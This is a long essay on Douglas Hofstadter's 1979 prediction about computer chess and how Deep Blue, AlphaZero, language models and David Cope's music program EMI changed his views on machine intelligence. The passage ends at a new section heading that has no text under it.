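# Hofstadter's 1979 chess prediction and his later change of mind about AI

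## The 1979 prediction and the reasoning behind it

In 1979 the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published his first book, *Gödel, Escher, Bach: An Eternal Golden Braid* (GEB), which won a Pulitzer Prize the following year and drew many young readers into artificial intelligence. Near the end of the book he made ten guesses about the future of the field. One was that no program would beat every human player at chess unless it also had general intelligence, meaning the ability to handle many different tasks, as people do. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM machine that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

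The guess grew out of the main argument of GEB. Hofstadter wanted to explain how a self can come from parts that have no self, such as neurons. He started from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of starting strings of symbols plus rules for turning them into new strings. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. His proof constructs a statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". According to The New York Review of Books, Hofstadter set out to write a "mere pamphlet" on the theorem and ended up with a large illustrated volume that ties it to the prints of M. C. Escher and the music of J. S. Bach. He connects them through the strange loop, his name for a path through the levels of a system that unexpectedly arrives back where it began. One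 of Bach's canons, for instance, climbs through six keys and finishes in the one it started from. Hofstadter thinks a mind is a strange loop. The science writer John Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, wrote that this may be the deepest idea he has met.

If a mind depends on its pattern rather than its material, a computer could have a mind. So Hofstadter's chess prediction was not a claim that machines cannot think. He regarded philosophers who doubted that machines could think, such as Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, as his opponents.

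GEB also contains a puzzle that explains a phrase in the prediction. The player starts with the string MI and tries to reach MU, using four rules: add a U after a final I, double everything that follows the M, replace III with U, or delete UU. A program that applies the rules blindly will produce strings forever. A person eventually gets fed up, stops, and looks at the rules from outside. Two of them leave the number of I's alone, one doubles it, and one subtracts three. Since the player starts with one I, the number of I's can never become a multiple of three. MU has zero I's, and zero is a multiple of three, so nobody can reach it. Hofstadter called this move "jumping out of the system" and considered it essential to real intelligence.

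### Ten questions and speculations

He would not call the ten items answers. They were personal opinions, he wrote, and might change as he learned more and as the field developed. In brief:

1. Will a program ever write beautiful music? Yes, but not soon, because it would first need emotions as complex as ours.
2. Will programmers put emotions into a machine explicitly? No. Emotions will arise indirectly, from the way a mind is organised.
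3. Will a thinking computer add fast? Perhaps not, since it will think about numbers much as people do.
4. Will there be chess programs that can beat anyone? No.
5. Will there be settings in memory that make a program cleverer, or keener on baseball? No.
6. Could someone tune a program to act like a particular person? No.
7. Will a program have a "heart", or only trivial operations? The bottom level holds only trivial operations, but the program will be too deep and murky for anyone to see that far down.
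8. Will programs become superintelligent? He did not know, and was unsure that the idea made sense.
9. Will intelligent programs differ from people? Yes, probably by more than most people differ from one another, because of their different bodies.
10. Will building one tell us what intelligence, consciousness and free will are? Sort of, depending on what "understand" means.

Most of these guesses rest on the idea that a mind can't be divided into independent parts. On this view, nobody can add emotions to a mind afterwards, increase its creativity separately, or extract one of its best skills, such as playing chess, and run it alone.

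Hofstadter's reply on chess opens with "No" but then slightly qualifies it. There may be programs that can beat anyone, he wrote, but none of them will be "exclusively chess players". He expected "programs of general intelligence" that would be "just as temperamental as people". Such a program might answer a request for a game with "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He argued that real intelligence depends on "a total overview capacity", a programmed ability to jump out of the system at least roughly as well as people can. Once a program has that, "you can't contain the program". *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, cites page 678 for the passage, though other printings have it several pages later.

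Hofstadter's prediction contains two claims, and one could be false while the other is true. The first is that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess. The second is that a generally intelligent program would have moods, might prefer poetry to chess, and would not keep to the task its makers had set. A narrow machine that beats the world champion refutes the first claim but doesn't test the second, because it isn't generally intelligent.

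The MU puzzle lends the claim about temperament some support. A person who steps back and sees that the search for MU is hopeless is using the same capacity as a chess player who steps back and asks why anyone should play chess. It is hard to see how a programmer could give a program this capacity within the game and block it everywhere else. But being able to look at a task from outside is different from wanting to leave it. Boredom is a matter of motive, and plenty of people who can look at chess from outside devote their lives to it. Hofstadter could reply that motives also arise from the organisation of a mind (his second speculation), but that is another guess and does not prove the claim about temperament.

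Davis read the whole passage as a remark about levels. At the object level a reasoner works within the game, and at the meta-level it thinks about the game. He took the theme of GEB to be that a reasoner needs to move between the two. He accepted that theme, but he recalled finding the chess forecast far-fetched even in 1979. He allowed that hindsight might be affecting his memory.

### Two ways to choose a move

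The claim about winning turns on how a player, human or mechanical, picks a move.

One way is look-ahead search: work through the possible moves, the replies, the replies to those, and score the positions at the end. The psychologist Christopher Chabris, in *The Last Human Champion*, puts the average number of legal moves in a chess position at 30 to 40. Take 35. If White looks one half-move ahead (one move by one side), there are 35 positions to score. After Black's reply there are 35 × 35, or 1,225. Six half-moves, three by each side, give

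35⁶ = 1,838,265,625

lines of play, or about 1.84 billion. At the end of each line the program applies a rough formula that counts the pieces and perhaps gives some credit for control of the centre or the safety of the king. Then it works backwards. Wherever it is Black's turn, the program assumes the reply that is worst for White, and wherever it is White's turn it takes the best move available. The first move with the highest surviving score is the one it plays.

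Much of this labour is unnecessary. Suppose White has already found a move that guarantees a score of +1. The program turns to another move and discovers that Black's first reply holds White to −3. There is no need to examine Black's other replies, because Black would never allow anything better than −3 and White already has +1 in hand. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning. It always yields a move with the same score as the full search. How much it saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves, and at its best, with the strongest move always first, the six-half-move search needs only about

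2 × 35³ = 85,750

lines (strictly, one fewer), which is some 21,000 times less work.

Under the tournament limit of forty moves in two hours, a player has three minutes a move. In that time, a program scoring a million positions a second could look five half-moves ahead without pruning and ten with perfect pruning. Each further half-move multiplies the work by 35 without pruning, by an average of about six with perfect pruning, and by something in between in real programs.

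The other way to choose a move is pattern recognition, which means seeing at a glance what kind of position is on the board and what kind of plan suits it. The classic evidence that strong players work like this comes from Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master. Around 1938 he began giving players unfamiliar positions and asking them to think aloud while choosing a move. His subjects ranged from club players to grandmasters, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. The grandmasters tended to have the right idea almost from the start. They chose better moves than the merely good players, but did not look much further ahead or consider many more possibilities.

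De Groot then tested what players take in at a glance. He showed a few players a position from a real game for between two and fifteen seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. The players of master strength put about 93 per cent of the pieces back correctly, an expert 72 per cent, and a weaker club player 51 per cent. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon checked whether masters simply have better memories by using boards with the pieces placed at random, and the master's advantage almost disappeared. Masters remember real positions well because they see familiar groups of pieces where a beginner sees twenty-odd separate objects.

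Hofstadter used this line of research in GEB. He wrote that a master looks at the board through a kind of filter and does not see bad moves, much as an ordinary player does not see illegal ones. He called this implicit pruning. A program prunes explicitly when it generates a move, examines it and then discards it, so it uses time on moves it rejects.

### The case for the prediction in 1979

In the late 1970s a sensible person could easily have agreed with Hofstadter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had worked out in the late 1940s how a computer might play chess. He distinguished a selective search, which follows up only promising moves, from an exhaustive search, which follows up every move, and he doubted that an exhaustive search could succeed. A move by White and a reply by Black offer about a thousand combinations, so a game of forty moves a side could run in some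 10¹²⁰ ways, and a machine checking a million of them every second would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ years. A program doesn't have to search to the end of the game, but Shannon's figure made it look as though a top program would need better judgement rather than more search, and he thought judgement would be hard to program.

Earlier forecasts of computer chess had also failed. In 1957 Simon, a founder of AI who later co-authored the experiment with random boards, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1967 the best program was playing in local amateur tournaments. In 1968 the Scottish master David Levy bet the AI researcher John McCarthy that no program would beat him in a match within a decade. He won the bet in 1978, beating the strongest program of the day 3½ to 1½. While Hofstadter was writing, the best programs played like good amateurs. Chabris notes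 that the first program to reach master level, Belle, built at Bell Labs, did so only in 1983.

GEB also introduces Hofstadter's Law in connection with computer chess. The Law states that a task always takes longer than expected, even after allowing for the Law. It appears in the chapter on recursion, near an account of look-ahead search. Hofstadter observed that the early estimate for a computer champion was ten years, and that when the ten years were up, the goal still seemed more than ten years away. This was a fair comment on Simon's forecast, and the forty years between that forecast and Deep Blue's victory fit the Law very well. But the delay does not support the speculation near the end of the book, which is about what sort of program will win rather than when.

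Hofstadter seems to have been most influenced by an argument from his friend Eliot Hearst, a psychology professor and strong chess master. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who wrote her doctorate under Hofstadter, describes it in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Hearst had written at length about the differences between human experts and chess programs. Experts recognise a configuration of pieces as an instance of a higher-level concept, which suggests a strategy, and programs of the time could not do this. Hearst convinced Hofstadter that without a general ability to perceive patterns and recognise abstract concepts, programs would never play as well as the best people.

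Hofstadter's argument was roughly that exhaustive search grows too fast to reach championship level, and that the best human players get around this problem by seeing what a position is about. They find the same idea in two boards that look quite different, which is close to what people do when they notice that two jokes, or two political scandals, are "the same". A program with that ability could apply it well beyond chess. It could also look at the whole game, and at its own play, from the outside, which Hofstadter calls "jumping out of the system". On this account, any program that could beat everyone at chess would also be able to discuss poetry.

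### From how people play to how chess must be played

The step from recognising chess patterns to having general intelligence is shaky even on the evidence available in 1979. When Chase and Simon scrambled the pieces, the master recalled the board hardly better than the beginner. The master had learned many thousands of positions that come up in chess, and this knowledge did not carry over to random arrangements of the same pieces. A program could in principle store a great many such patterns and still be unable to hold a conversation.

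The more serious flaw is the argument's earlier step from how people play chess to how chess must be played. De Groot had studied human beings, who can examine perhaps a few dozen positions before they have to move, and who lose track of them as they go. A player with those limits needs some way of ignoring nearly everything on the board, and people do this through pattern recognition. It doesn't follow that a player without those limits needs it too. The prediction also depends on assuming that look-ahead search would stop improving somewhere below the level of the world champion. Neither de Groot's results nor Hearst's comparison could show that, because they described what programs lacked, not whether a program could win without it.

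Chabris made much the same objection in 1996, writing that the debate over chess and intelligence had tended to equate intelligent thinking with human-style thinking. He added that Shannon had not foreseen the enormous growth in computer speed or the mathematical tricks that reduce the work of an exhaustive search. Both were well under way before GEB appeared. Hearst compared human and machine chess in a 1977 collection, *Chess Skill in Man and Machine*. In another chapter of the same book, David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University described their program Chess 4.5. They had begun with a selective search, which tried to pick out plausible moves as a person would, but replaced it with an exhaustive search in 1973. The program got stronger, and in February 1977 it won the Minnesota Open against human players.

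## What Deep Blue showed about chess and thinking

Exhaustive search kept improving for another twenty years, largely because computers kept getting faster. In the 1980s Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, designed a chess machine called Deep Thought. IBM then hired him and his colleague Murray Campbell, and their next machine was Deep Blue. It first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. Deep Blue won the opening game, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. IBM strengthened the machine, and it won the rematch 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997. Kasparov lost the last game in 19 moves.

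Deep Blue relied on look-ahead search with alpha-beta pruning. In slides for Hot Chips, a chip design conference, its builders described 30 linked computers, each with 16 chips made only for chess, and put the average speed at 200 million positions a second. In a 2002 paper, Campbell, Hsu and their colleague Joseph Hoane gave a lower average, 126 million, for its longer searches in the 1997 match. The lower figure is the better guide because it comes from the games.

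At that rate, three minutes is enough for nearly 23 billion positions. The 1996 machine was somewhat slower. Horgan, in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, interviewed the builders three weeks after the first match, and Campbell told him that a single move might rest on a search of some 20 billion. The team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, added that the machine examined all possible moves up to 12 half-moves ahead and followed some lines further. With 35 legal moves in each position, 12 half-moves without pruning would produce

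35¹² ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁸

lines of play, and a machine checking 100 million a second would need more than a thousand years to get through them. Perfect pruning reduces the number to about

2 × 35⁶ ≈ 3.7 billion,

which is 37 seconds' work. Campbell's 20 billion is a few times the ideal figure, about what one would expect from a program that usually, but not always, tries the best move first. So fast chips alone would have been nowhere near enough.

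Deep Blue also contained a lot of chess knowledge. Its builders tried to include every scoring term they could find in chess books, plus terms to cover the known weaknesses of computers. By 1997 the scoring formula had about 8,000 features. But people had supplied this knowledge, and the machine applied it by adding up numbers. Hoane told Horgan that techniques meant to mimic human judgement had "failed miserably".

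### Hofstadter's concession

Hofstadter gave up his view of chess more than a year before Deep Blue won a match. In February 1996 he spoke to The New York Times for a story that The Spokesman-Review also ran, as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He called the machine's win in the opening game a watershed but said it had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but thought a chess player could bypass deep thinking "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

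Kasparov had just won the match when the story appeared, so Hofstadter could have said that his prediction still stood. He conceded anyway. He had based the prediction on the belief that search without understanding would stop improving somewhere below the world champion's level, and Deep Blue's win in one game against Kasparov was enough to undermine that belief.

Hofstadter still treated the question as open. In October 1997, five months after the rematch, he began a series of public symposia at Stanford with a day on chess and Go. According to Stanford News Service's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia*, the speakers included his friend Eliot Hearst, whose comparison of experts and programs had helped persuade him in the 1970s, and Monroe Newborn, a computer scientist who argued that programs like Deep Blue do think when they play.

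Hofstadter's later remarks vary more in tone than in substance. In his new preface to the twentieth-anniversary edition of GEB, he considered revising the book and decided to leave it unchanged. The mathematician John Casti, reviewing that edition in *Why being stranded is so inspiring* (Times Higher Education, 2000), listed the "completely wrong" chess prediction among the claims Hofstadter had been tempted to update. In a January 2007 interview, Hofstadter said he would not have expected "a rather boring kind of chess program architecture" to defeat the world champion. He still denied that such a program had any intelligence, but he now thought there might be some truth in the claim that growing computer power would produce machines with some things in common with minds.

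In 2013 he sounded more dismissive. James Somers profiled him for The Atlantic, and The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013) reprinted his comments on chess: "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He said it doesn't tell us anything about how people play. The next year, at a meeting at Google, he said he had been "dead wrong" about chess.

These two remarks are compatible, since one is about what Deep Blue teaches us about the human mind and the other is about what kind of machine can win. But "so what?" understates the importance of the result even by Hofstadter's own standard, because he wanted AI to explain thinking, and Deep Blue had shown that a task people perform by thinking can also be done in a quite different way. That may reveal little about Kasparov, but it shows that good play is poor evidence of how the player chose the moves, which Hofstadter had not known in 1979.

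### Did Deep Blue think?

Others drew different conclusions from the same match, and one of them used the same comparison. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, an article for The New York Times after the rematch, the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

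For Hofstadter, flying stands for winning at chess and flapping stands for thinking, so a machine can win without thinking, just as an aircraft flies without flapping. McDermott takes flying to stand for thinking and flapping for the particular way people do it, so a machine can think without thinking like a person. The comparison can't show which of them is right because each man builds his own view of thinking into it. Anything that stays up in the air and travels is flying, however it does it, but the two men disagree about whether thinking also counts as thinking however it is done.

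McDermott had another argument that doesn't depend on the comparison. Many commentators said that Deep Blue had no intelligence because it searched "blindly". He replied that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. We call it insight when the right one "just occurs" to the grandmaster, but if a computer did the same thing, we would see it laboriously checking all 10,000 and call it blind.

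Hofstadter could hardly object to this in principle, since GEB argues at length that a mind can arise from mindless parts. His complaint was that Deep Blue's parts were organised in the wrong way. McDermott also thought that Deep Blue fell short, but for the simpler reason that it was too narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He concluded that it is not "actually intelligent" but is a "little bit" intelligent, since it knows a tremendous amount about one tiny area. This is fairly close to Hofstadter's position. Neither man thought the machine had general intelligence, and much of their remaining disagreement is over whether to call a very narrow skill "intelligent".

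In the 1996 story, Herbert Simon was happy to use the word "thinking" for what Deep Blue did. He defined human thought as a great capacity for recognition plus selective search, and he credited Deep Blue with both, in different proportions. He admitted he had not expected brute force to bring computers level with people. But his account makes Deep Blue sound more like a person than it was, because alpha-beta pruning skips moves by comparing scores, which requires no recognition of what the position is about.

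John Searle, one of the philosophers Hofstadter had argued against for years, told the same newspaper that building a better chess player mattered no more than building a pocket calculator. He said that chess is a game of perfect information, so every position has a best move. He also said that a machine must be conscious to have human intelligence. He was right that every position has a best move, but nobody has built a machine that can always find it, and Deep Blue had to rely on estimates good enough to beat Kasparov. Hofstadter later made a milder version of Searle's comparison, writing that Deep Blue "taught us that chess is more mechanical than we had realized", as earlier computers had done for arithmetic. He and Searle agreed about Deep Blue for opposite reasons, since Searle thought that no program could think merely by running, while Hofstadter thought that one with the right organisation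 could.

In MIT Technology Review (2007), Daniel Dennett, a philosopher and friend of Hofstadter's, mocked the "caviling" of people who say that machines don't really play chess, or don't play it as people do. He wrote that Kasparov's brain is also a massively parallel search engine with excellent ways of avoiding unlikely moves. In his view, saying that Kasparov uses intuition just means that Kasparov doesn't know how he does it. Dennett also argued that although Deep Blue's designers did much of its analysis in advance, Kasparov likewise relied on analysis he had learned from teachers and books.

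Dennett is right that a player's own report is weak evidence of what goes on in the player's brain, but he goes too far in saying there is no evidence that Kasparov and Deep Blue work differently. The experiments with scrambled boards did not ask masters to describe their thoughts, and the results are what one would expect if masters rely heavily on recognition. Deep Blue, by contrast, scored scrambled positions the same way it scored any others.

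The only clear difference Dennett saw between the best human and computer chess was that computers can't judge when to accept a draw. To offer a draw, accept one or resign, a player has to consider life outside the game, where time is short and other things matter. This bears on Hofstadter's idea of a program that would rather discuss poetry. When Kasparov offered a draw early in the fifth game of the 1996 match, Deep Blue's team had to answer because the machine never accepted draws. The team refused, and Deep Blue lost the game.

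Dennett compared such matters to the covert shoving in a football match, which is no part of the real contest. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier took the opposite view in *Why the Deep Blues?*. He wrote that chess is a little like poker, because players stare each other down and project confidence, and that people call the computer intelligent only after leaving out the parts of the game it can't see. Lanier has a point about chess as people play it, but Hofstadter's prediction was about beating everyone at chess, and a program can do that without being able to stare down an opponent.

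### Kasparov's win in 1996 and his defeat in 1997

Ernest Davis wrote his review of GEB between the two matches. He judged that events had "thoroughly disproved" the prediction, but he emphasised how little Deep Blue knew. It could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one. A person sees that it won't, because bishops move diagonally and so stay on the same colour. The same kind of reasoning solves the MU puzzle.

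But Davis also thought the 1996 match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right". He argued that Kasparov won by stepping outside the game and working out where Deep Blue was weak. The machine's builders gave a similar account. Tan told Horgan that Kasparov had changed his style and strategy after losing the first game, and Hoane wondered whether Kasparov had learned all he could about the machine by the end.

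In 1997 Kasparov again chose openings and plans that he thought would trouble a computer, but he lost the match. His reasoning about the machine may even have misled him. He resigned the second game, apparently because he trusted that Deep Blue had calculated everything, but analysts soon found what looked like a draw in the final position.

Davis had anticipated a defeat, writing that even if a later program beat every human player within a match, a reasoner who can abstract would still have creative and adaptive powers far beyond one who can't. Deep Blue's 1997 win doesn't refute this, and its inability to answer the bishop question supports it. But Hofstadter had made a stronger claim in GEB, that a program would need the ability to abstract to beat everyone at chess, and that turned out to be wrong.

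Deep Blue's one-point win in a single match did not quite show that a program could beat every human player. Vladimir Kramnik drew a match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew one with Deep Junior in 2003. In 2006 a newer version of Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, by then world champion, 4–2, which largely settled the question.

### The AI effect

Hofstadter's concession is open to suspicion because he had counted championship chess as a sign of general intelligence, and said that chess had never needed thought only after a machine reached that level. People in the field call this kind of shift the AI effect. Hofstadter knew of it long before Deep Blue. GEB records a version that he named Tesler's Theorem, after the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet."

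The effect was easy to find in 1996 and 1997. Tan told Horgan that his chess project was "not AI". He explained that people call a problem AI before they understand it, and that once they understand it, they can reduce it to an algorithm. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked The New York Times what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. In The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord observes that chess can in theory be reduced to mathematics, and he makes the ability to create the true test instead.

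Hofstadter's case differs in that he had committed himself in print to a link between champion-level chess and general intelligence. When Deep Blue beat the champion, either it had general intelligence or the link did not exist. Deep Blue couldn't explain what checkmate is, so it plainly lacked general intelligence, and Hofstadter was right to give up the link. He kept his idea of intelligence but changed his mind about whether chess was a good test of it, and he said openly that he had been mistaken.

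The charge is fairer against his next claim in the same 1996 conversation, that chess lacks the emotional depth of music and literature. He could have noticed this in 1979, but according to the newspaper, GEB had grouped chess with musical composition and literature as a creative pursuit. He offered this reason only after his prediction had failed, so it deserves some suspicion. Music and literature also had the same weakness as chess as tests, because he had not shown that a machine would need a mind to pass them.

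### Learned pattern recognition

Deep Blue won mostly by search, so someone could still defend part of the original argument, the claim that real chess understanding of the kind Hearst described would come only with general intelligence. Later programs tested that claim more directly.

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, introduced AlphaZero. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) describes it as the program on which all modern engines build. AlphaZero began with only the rules and played millions of games against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The program then searches mainly the moves that the network rates highly. The search usually finds somewhat better moves than the network's first guess, so training the network on the results improves its first guesses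 in later games.

In 1,000 games against Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional engines, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish and about two thousand times as many for Deep Blue. AlphaZero's search comes much closer to what GEB called implicit pruning, because it barely considers moves that the network rates as bad.

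A second DeepMind system, which Anian Ruoss and colleagues described in 2024, did not search during play. They had Stockfish score the legal moves in each position from ten million online games, which produced about 15 billion scores, and trained a network to predict them. To play, the system predicts a score for each legal move and chooses the highest, without working through any replies. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. It depended on search indirectly, because Stockfish had searched to produce the training scores. Its input was also only the current position, so it could not detect when it was repeating earlier positions and heading for a draw.

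In some ways, these programs undermine the 1979 argument more than Deep Blue did. Hofstadter and Hearst were right that pattern recognition can replace an enormous amount of search. The mistake was to think that this ability had to be general. AlphaZero's method also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi, but each game needed its own separately trained network, and these networks can only evaluate positions and suggest moves.

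### Programs that can discuss poetry

Language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can talk about poetry and thousands of other subjects, so they are much closer to the general program Hofstadter imagined than Deep Blue was, but for a long time they were poor at chess.

Researchers usually give their strength as an Elo rating. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player should score on average

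1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points a game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. Beginners may have ratings of a few hundred, and the best human players are above 2800.

*LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 models by having them choose actions within a conversation. OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, reached a rating of only 758 against chess engines. *ChessArena* (2026) found similarly weak play across 13 models and more than 800 games. No model beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

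Other tests have produced much higher numbers. In 2025 the competition site Kaggle began ranking models on chess played entirely in text. Chessdom reported that the models had no tools and no program to check their moves. OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition. By early 2026 two Gemini 3 models led the ranking, far ahead of the Gemini 2.5 generation, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. That April, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed a separate leaderboard on which Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 1869, about the level of a good club player.

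The gap between 758 and 1869 is partly progress and partly a difference in method. An Elo rating has meaning only relative to a pool of opponents, and a test that penalizes illegal moves heavily will give lower ratings than one that allows a second try. In long games, even some models from 2026 still lose track of where the pieces are, and they play much better when a program supplies the position. The models of early 2026 probably play at a level somewhere between a novice and a good club player, and newer ones may well be stronger.

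This counts against the assumption behind the 1979 prediction that a single ability to see what matters serves for both chess and conversation. It doesn't contradict the prediction itself, which did not say that every general program could beat everyone. The models can explain why a bishop never changes colour, which Deep Blue couldn't do, but Deep Blue would easily beat them at chess. They also don't ask to stop playing and talk about poetry, though this is weak evidence about temperament because their makers train them to do what users ask.

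Queen, a model that Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton released in October 2026, combines the two abilities. A network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero reads the board, and a small language model turns its output into a move and an explanation. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives Queen's rating as 2697, which is strong grandmaster level. The engine's network alone is rated 2987, so by the formula above it should score about 84 per cent against Queen. Without that network, the language model lost all 32 of its games. Its rating of 514 means little more than "very weak", because the formula can't give a precise rating to a player who never scores, and a small model's results don't show how well the largest models can play. In Queen, at least, nearly all the chess ability is in the engine's network, which its makers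 can remove and run separately.

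## Music and language as the next tests, 1996 to 2022

In February 1996, Hofstadter gave up chess as a test of mind and replaced it with music and literature. According to The Spokesman-Review, he said chess is "cerebral and intellectual" but has none of the "mortality, resignation, joy" that music deals with. He thought a machine might one day learn from experience and feel things as people do. But if a computer created music or literature at an artistic level, he said, "I would feel this is a terrible thing."

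Hofstadter's first speculation in GEB was that a program would write beautiful music, but not soon. He argued that a program would have to make its own way through the world to acquire emotions like ours. He allowed that there could be "forgeries", shallow imitations of the syntax of earlier music. But he called the idea that a cheap mail-order music box might soon produce new Chopin or Bach "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". He later told Melanie Mitchell, "I would have staked my life on it."

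In the spring of 1995, Hofstadter came across a mazurka in the style of Chopin, written by a program, and it shook him badly. This timing suggests that his reason for choosing music as a test in 1996 was not that machines were still incapable of it.

### How EMI composes

David Cope, a professor of music at the University of California at Santa Cruz, began the program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI, or Emmy), in 1981. In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter reduces its method to two steps, chopping up and reassembling. Cope gives the program pieces by one composer. It looks for structures that recur in them, cuts the music into fragments and joins them in a new order.

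Two constraints keep the result coherent. First, each voice must move from fragment to fragment much as it does in the source pieces. If a bar of one mazurka leads the melody to a G, a fragment of another mazurka that begins on G can follow it, even though Chopin never put the two together. Second, fragments tend to keep their relative positions, so one from near the end of a piece tends to go near the end of the new one. Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where a piece must fit its neighbours and also make sense in the picture.

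The program can follow this procedure without ever having heard music. Yet when Hofstadter played the mazurka on his own piano, he found it slightly nostalgic and a bit Polish, with a few small glitches and no sign of plagiarism. He had been certain that nobody could fool him about Chopin. He also admitted that he would have paid little attention to EMI's design if he had only read about it, a mistake similar to the one he had made with chess.

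### The vote at the Eastman School

Hofstadter then took EMI on a lecture tour and had his audiences vote on which music was real. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, a pianist played two mazurkas, a little-known one by Chopin and one by EMI. Nearly all the composition and music-theory faculty in the audience took EMI's piece for the real Chopin. Kala Pierson, a student who was there, wrote to Hofstadter that she and most of her friends had made the same mistake, and that there was "a collective gasp" when he gave the answer.

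This was a weak experiment because everyone heard the same two pieces, which gives only one comparison however large the audience. If EMI's music were indistinguishable from Chopin's, a majority would pick the wrong piece about half the time. Somebody also chose the two mazurkas, and may have paired an unusually good imitation with a less typical Chopin piece. Ten pairs picked at random would be far more informative, since the majority would be wrong about all ten by chance only once in 1,024 trials.

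Other votes went both ways. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces in the style of Bach and took EMI's for the genuine one. They decided that the piece by Steve Larson, a music theorist who taught there, was the computer's. But in Hofstadter's own lectures, about two-thirds of the audience usually identified the real Bach. If the people who couldn't hear a difference guessed evenly, and a share *k* could hear it, then

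*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 2/3,

which makes *k* one-third. On that reading there was something to hear, and most people missed it.

For Hofstadter, though, one success mattered more than the average. He had believed that music without feeling behind it would sound empty to trained listeners, but a roomful of them had just preferred such music to Chopin.

### Three causes for pessimism

Hofstadter gave his fullest response in a long essay, "Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye—and Doing My Best Not to Flinch", and made many of the same points in *Sounds Like Bach*. He had long accepted that people are machines of a kind, but he was troubled that a mechanism thousands or millions of times simpler than a brain might produce the music that moved him most. In his gloomier moods, he thought the explanation might be that Chopin, music or the human mind was shallower than he had believed, and he wrote that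 the last would be "the ultimate affront to human dignity".

Another explanation is the one Hofstadter had given for Deep Blue. EMI could bypass whatever Chopin felt, just as a machine could bypass Kasparov's deep thinking, and Chopin would be as deep as before. EMI could obviously do this by using fragments that all came from people who did have feelings. Hofstadter told The New York Times in 1997 that he took some comfort, but not much, from the fact that EMI did not create a style of its own.

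I think the comfort was small because Hofstadter wanted different things from chess and music. A chess move is good if it wins, whoever or whatever found it. But he had always taken music as "direct soul-to-soul messages", and a message loses its meaning if nobody sent it. If EMI could write piece after piece that moved him as Chopin's did, he would lose his trust that he had ever heard a person in Chopin's music, even if this proved nothing about the composer.

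Hofstadter withdrew his scorn for the music box and, a quarter of a century after GEB, said he was "not quite sure" what to make of the rest of his 1979 speculation. He still distinguished the surface of a style from its core, and suggested that programs might never reach the innermost circle of the target, though he wondered who would still notice. Read strictly, GEB's speculation also partly survives, since it allowed for forgeries and ruled out only new kinds of beauty. But he had called forgeries shallow, and this one did not sound that way to him.

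### Kurzweil and the meeting at Google

EMI alarmed Hofstadter, and so did the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecast from the exponential growth of computing power that machines would overtake human intelligence within decades. Hofstadter organised public symposia on such forecasts at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in April 2000, and invited Kurzweil to take part. He remained very sceptical of the forecasts but didn't dismiss them. In a 2007 interview he compared the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec to good food blended with dog excrement, so that nobody could tell which was which.

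In May 2014 Hofstadter spoke to about 20 engineers at Google, which by then employed Kurzweil. Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) opens with the scene. She was in the room, but her quotations come from a later interview with him, and she vouches for their content and tone, not their exact wording. He told the engineers he was "terrified". He went through his errors about chess and then EMI, which he said threatened "to destroy what I most cherished about humanity". Many of his listeners had gone into AI after reading GEB, and they looked mystified.

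According to Mitchell, Hofstadter feared that intelligence and creativity would prove too easy to produce, and that a "bag of tricks" would be enough. He did not fear hostile machines, or even very clever ones. This explanation fits everything he had written about EMI, but it doesn't quite fit all the remarks she reports. He also said that if Kurzweil was right "we will be relics", and that he did not want his children "to be left in the dust". A machine as complex as a brain could also leave people in the dust, so this is a separate worry, and he had it nine years before he spoke publicly of alarm in 2023.

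### "His car and her car"

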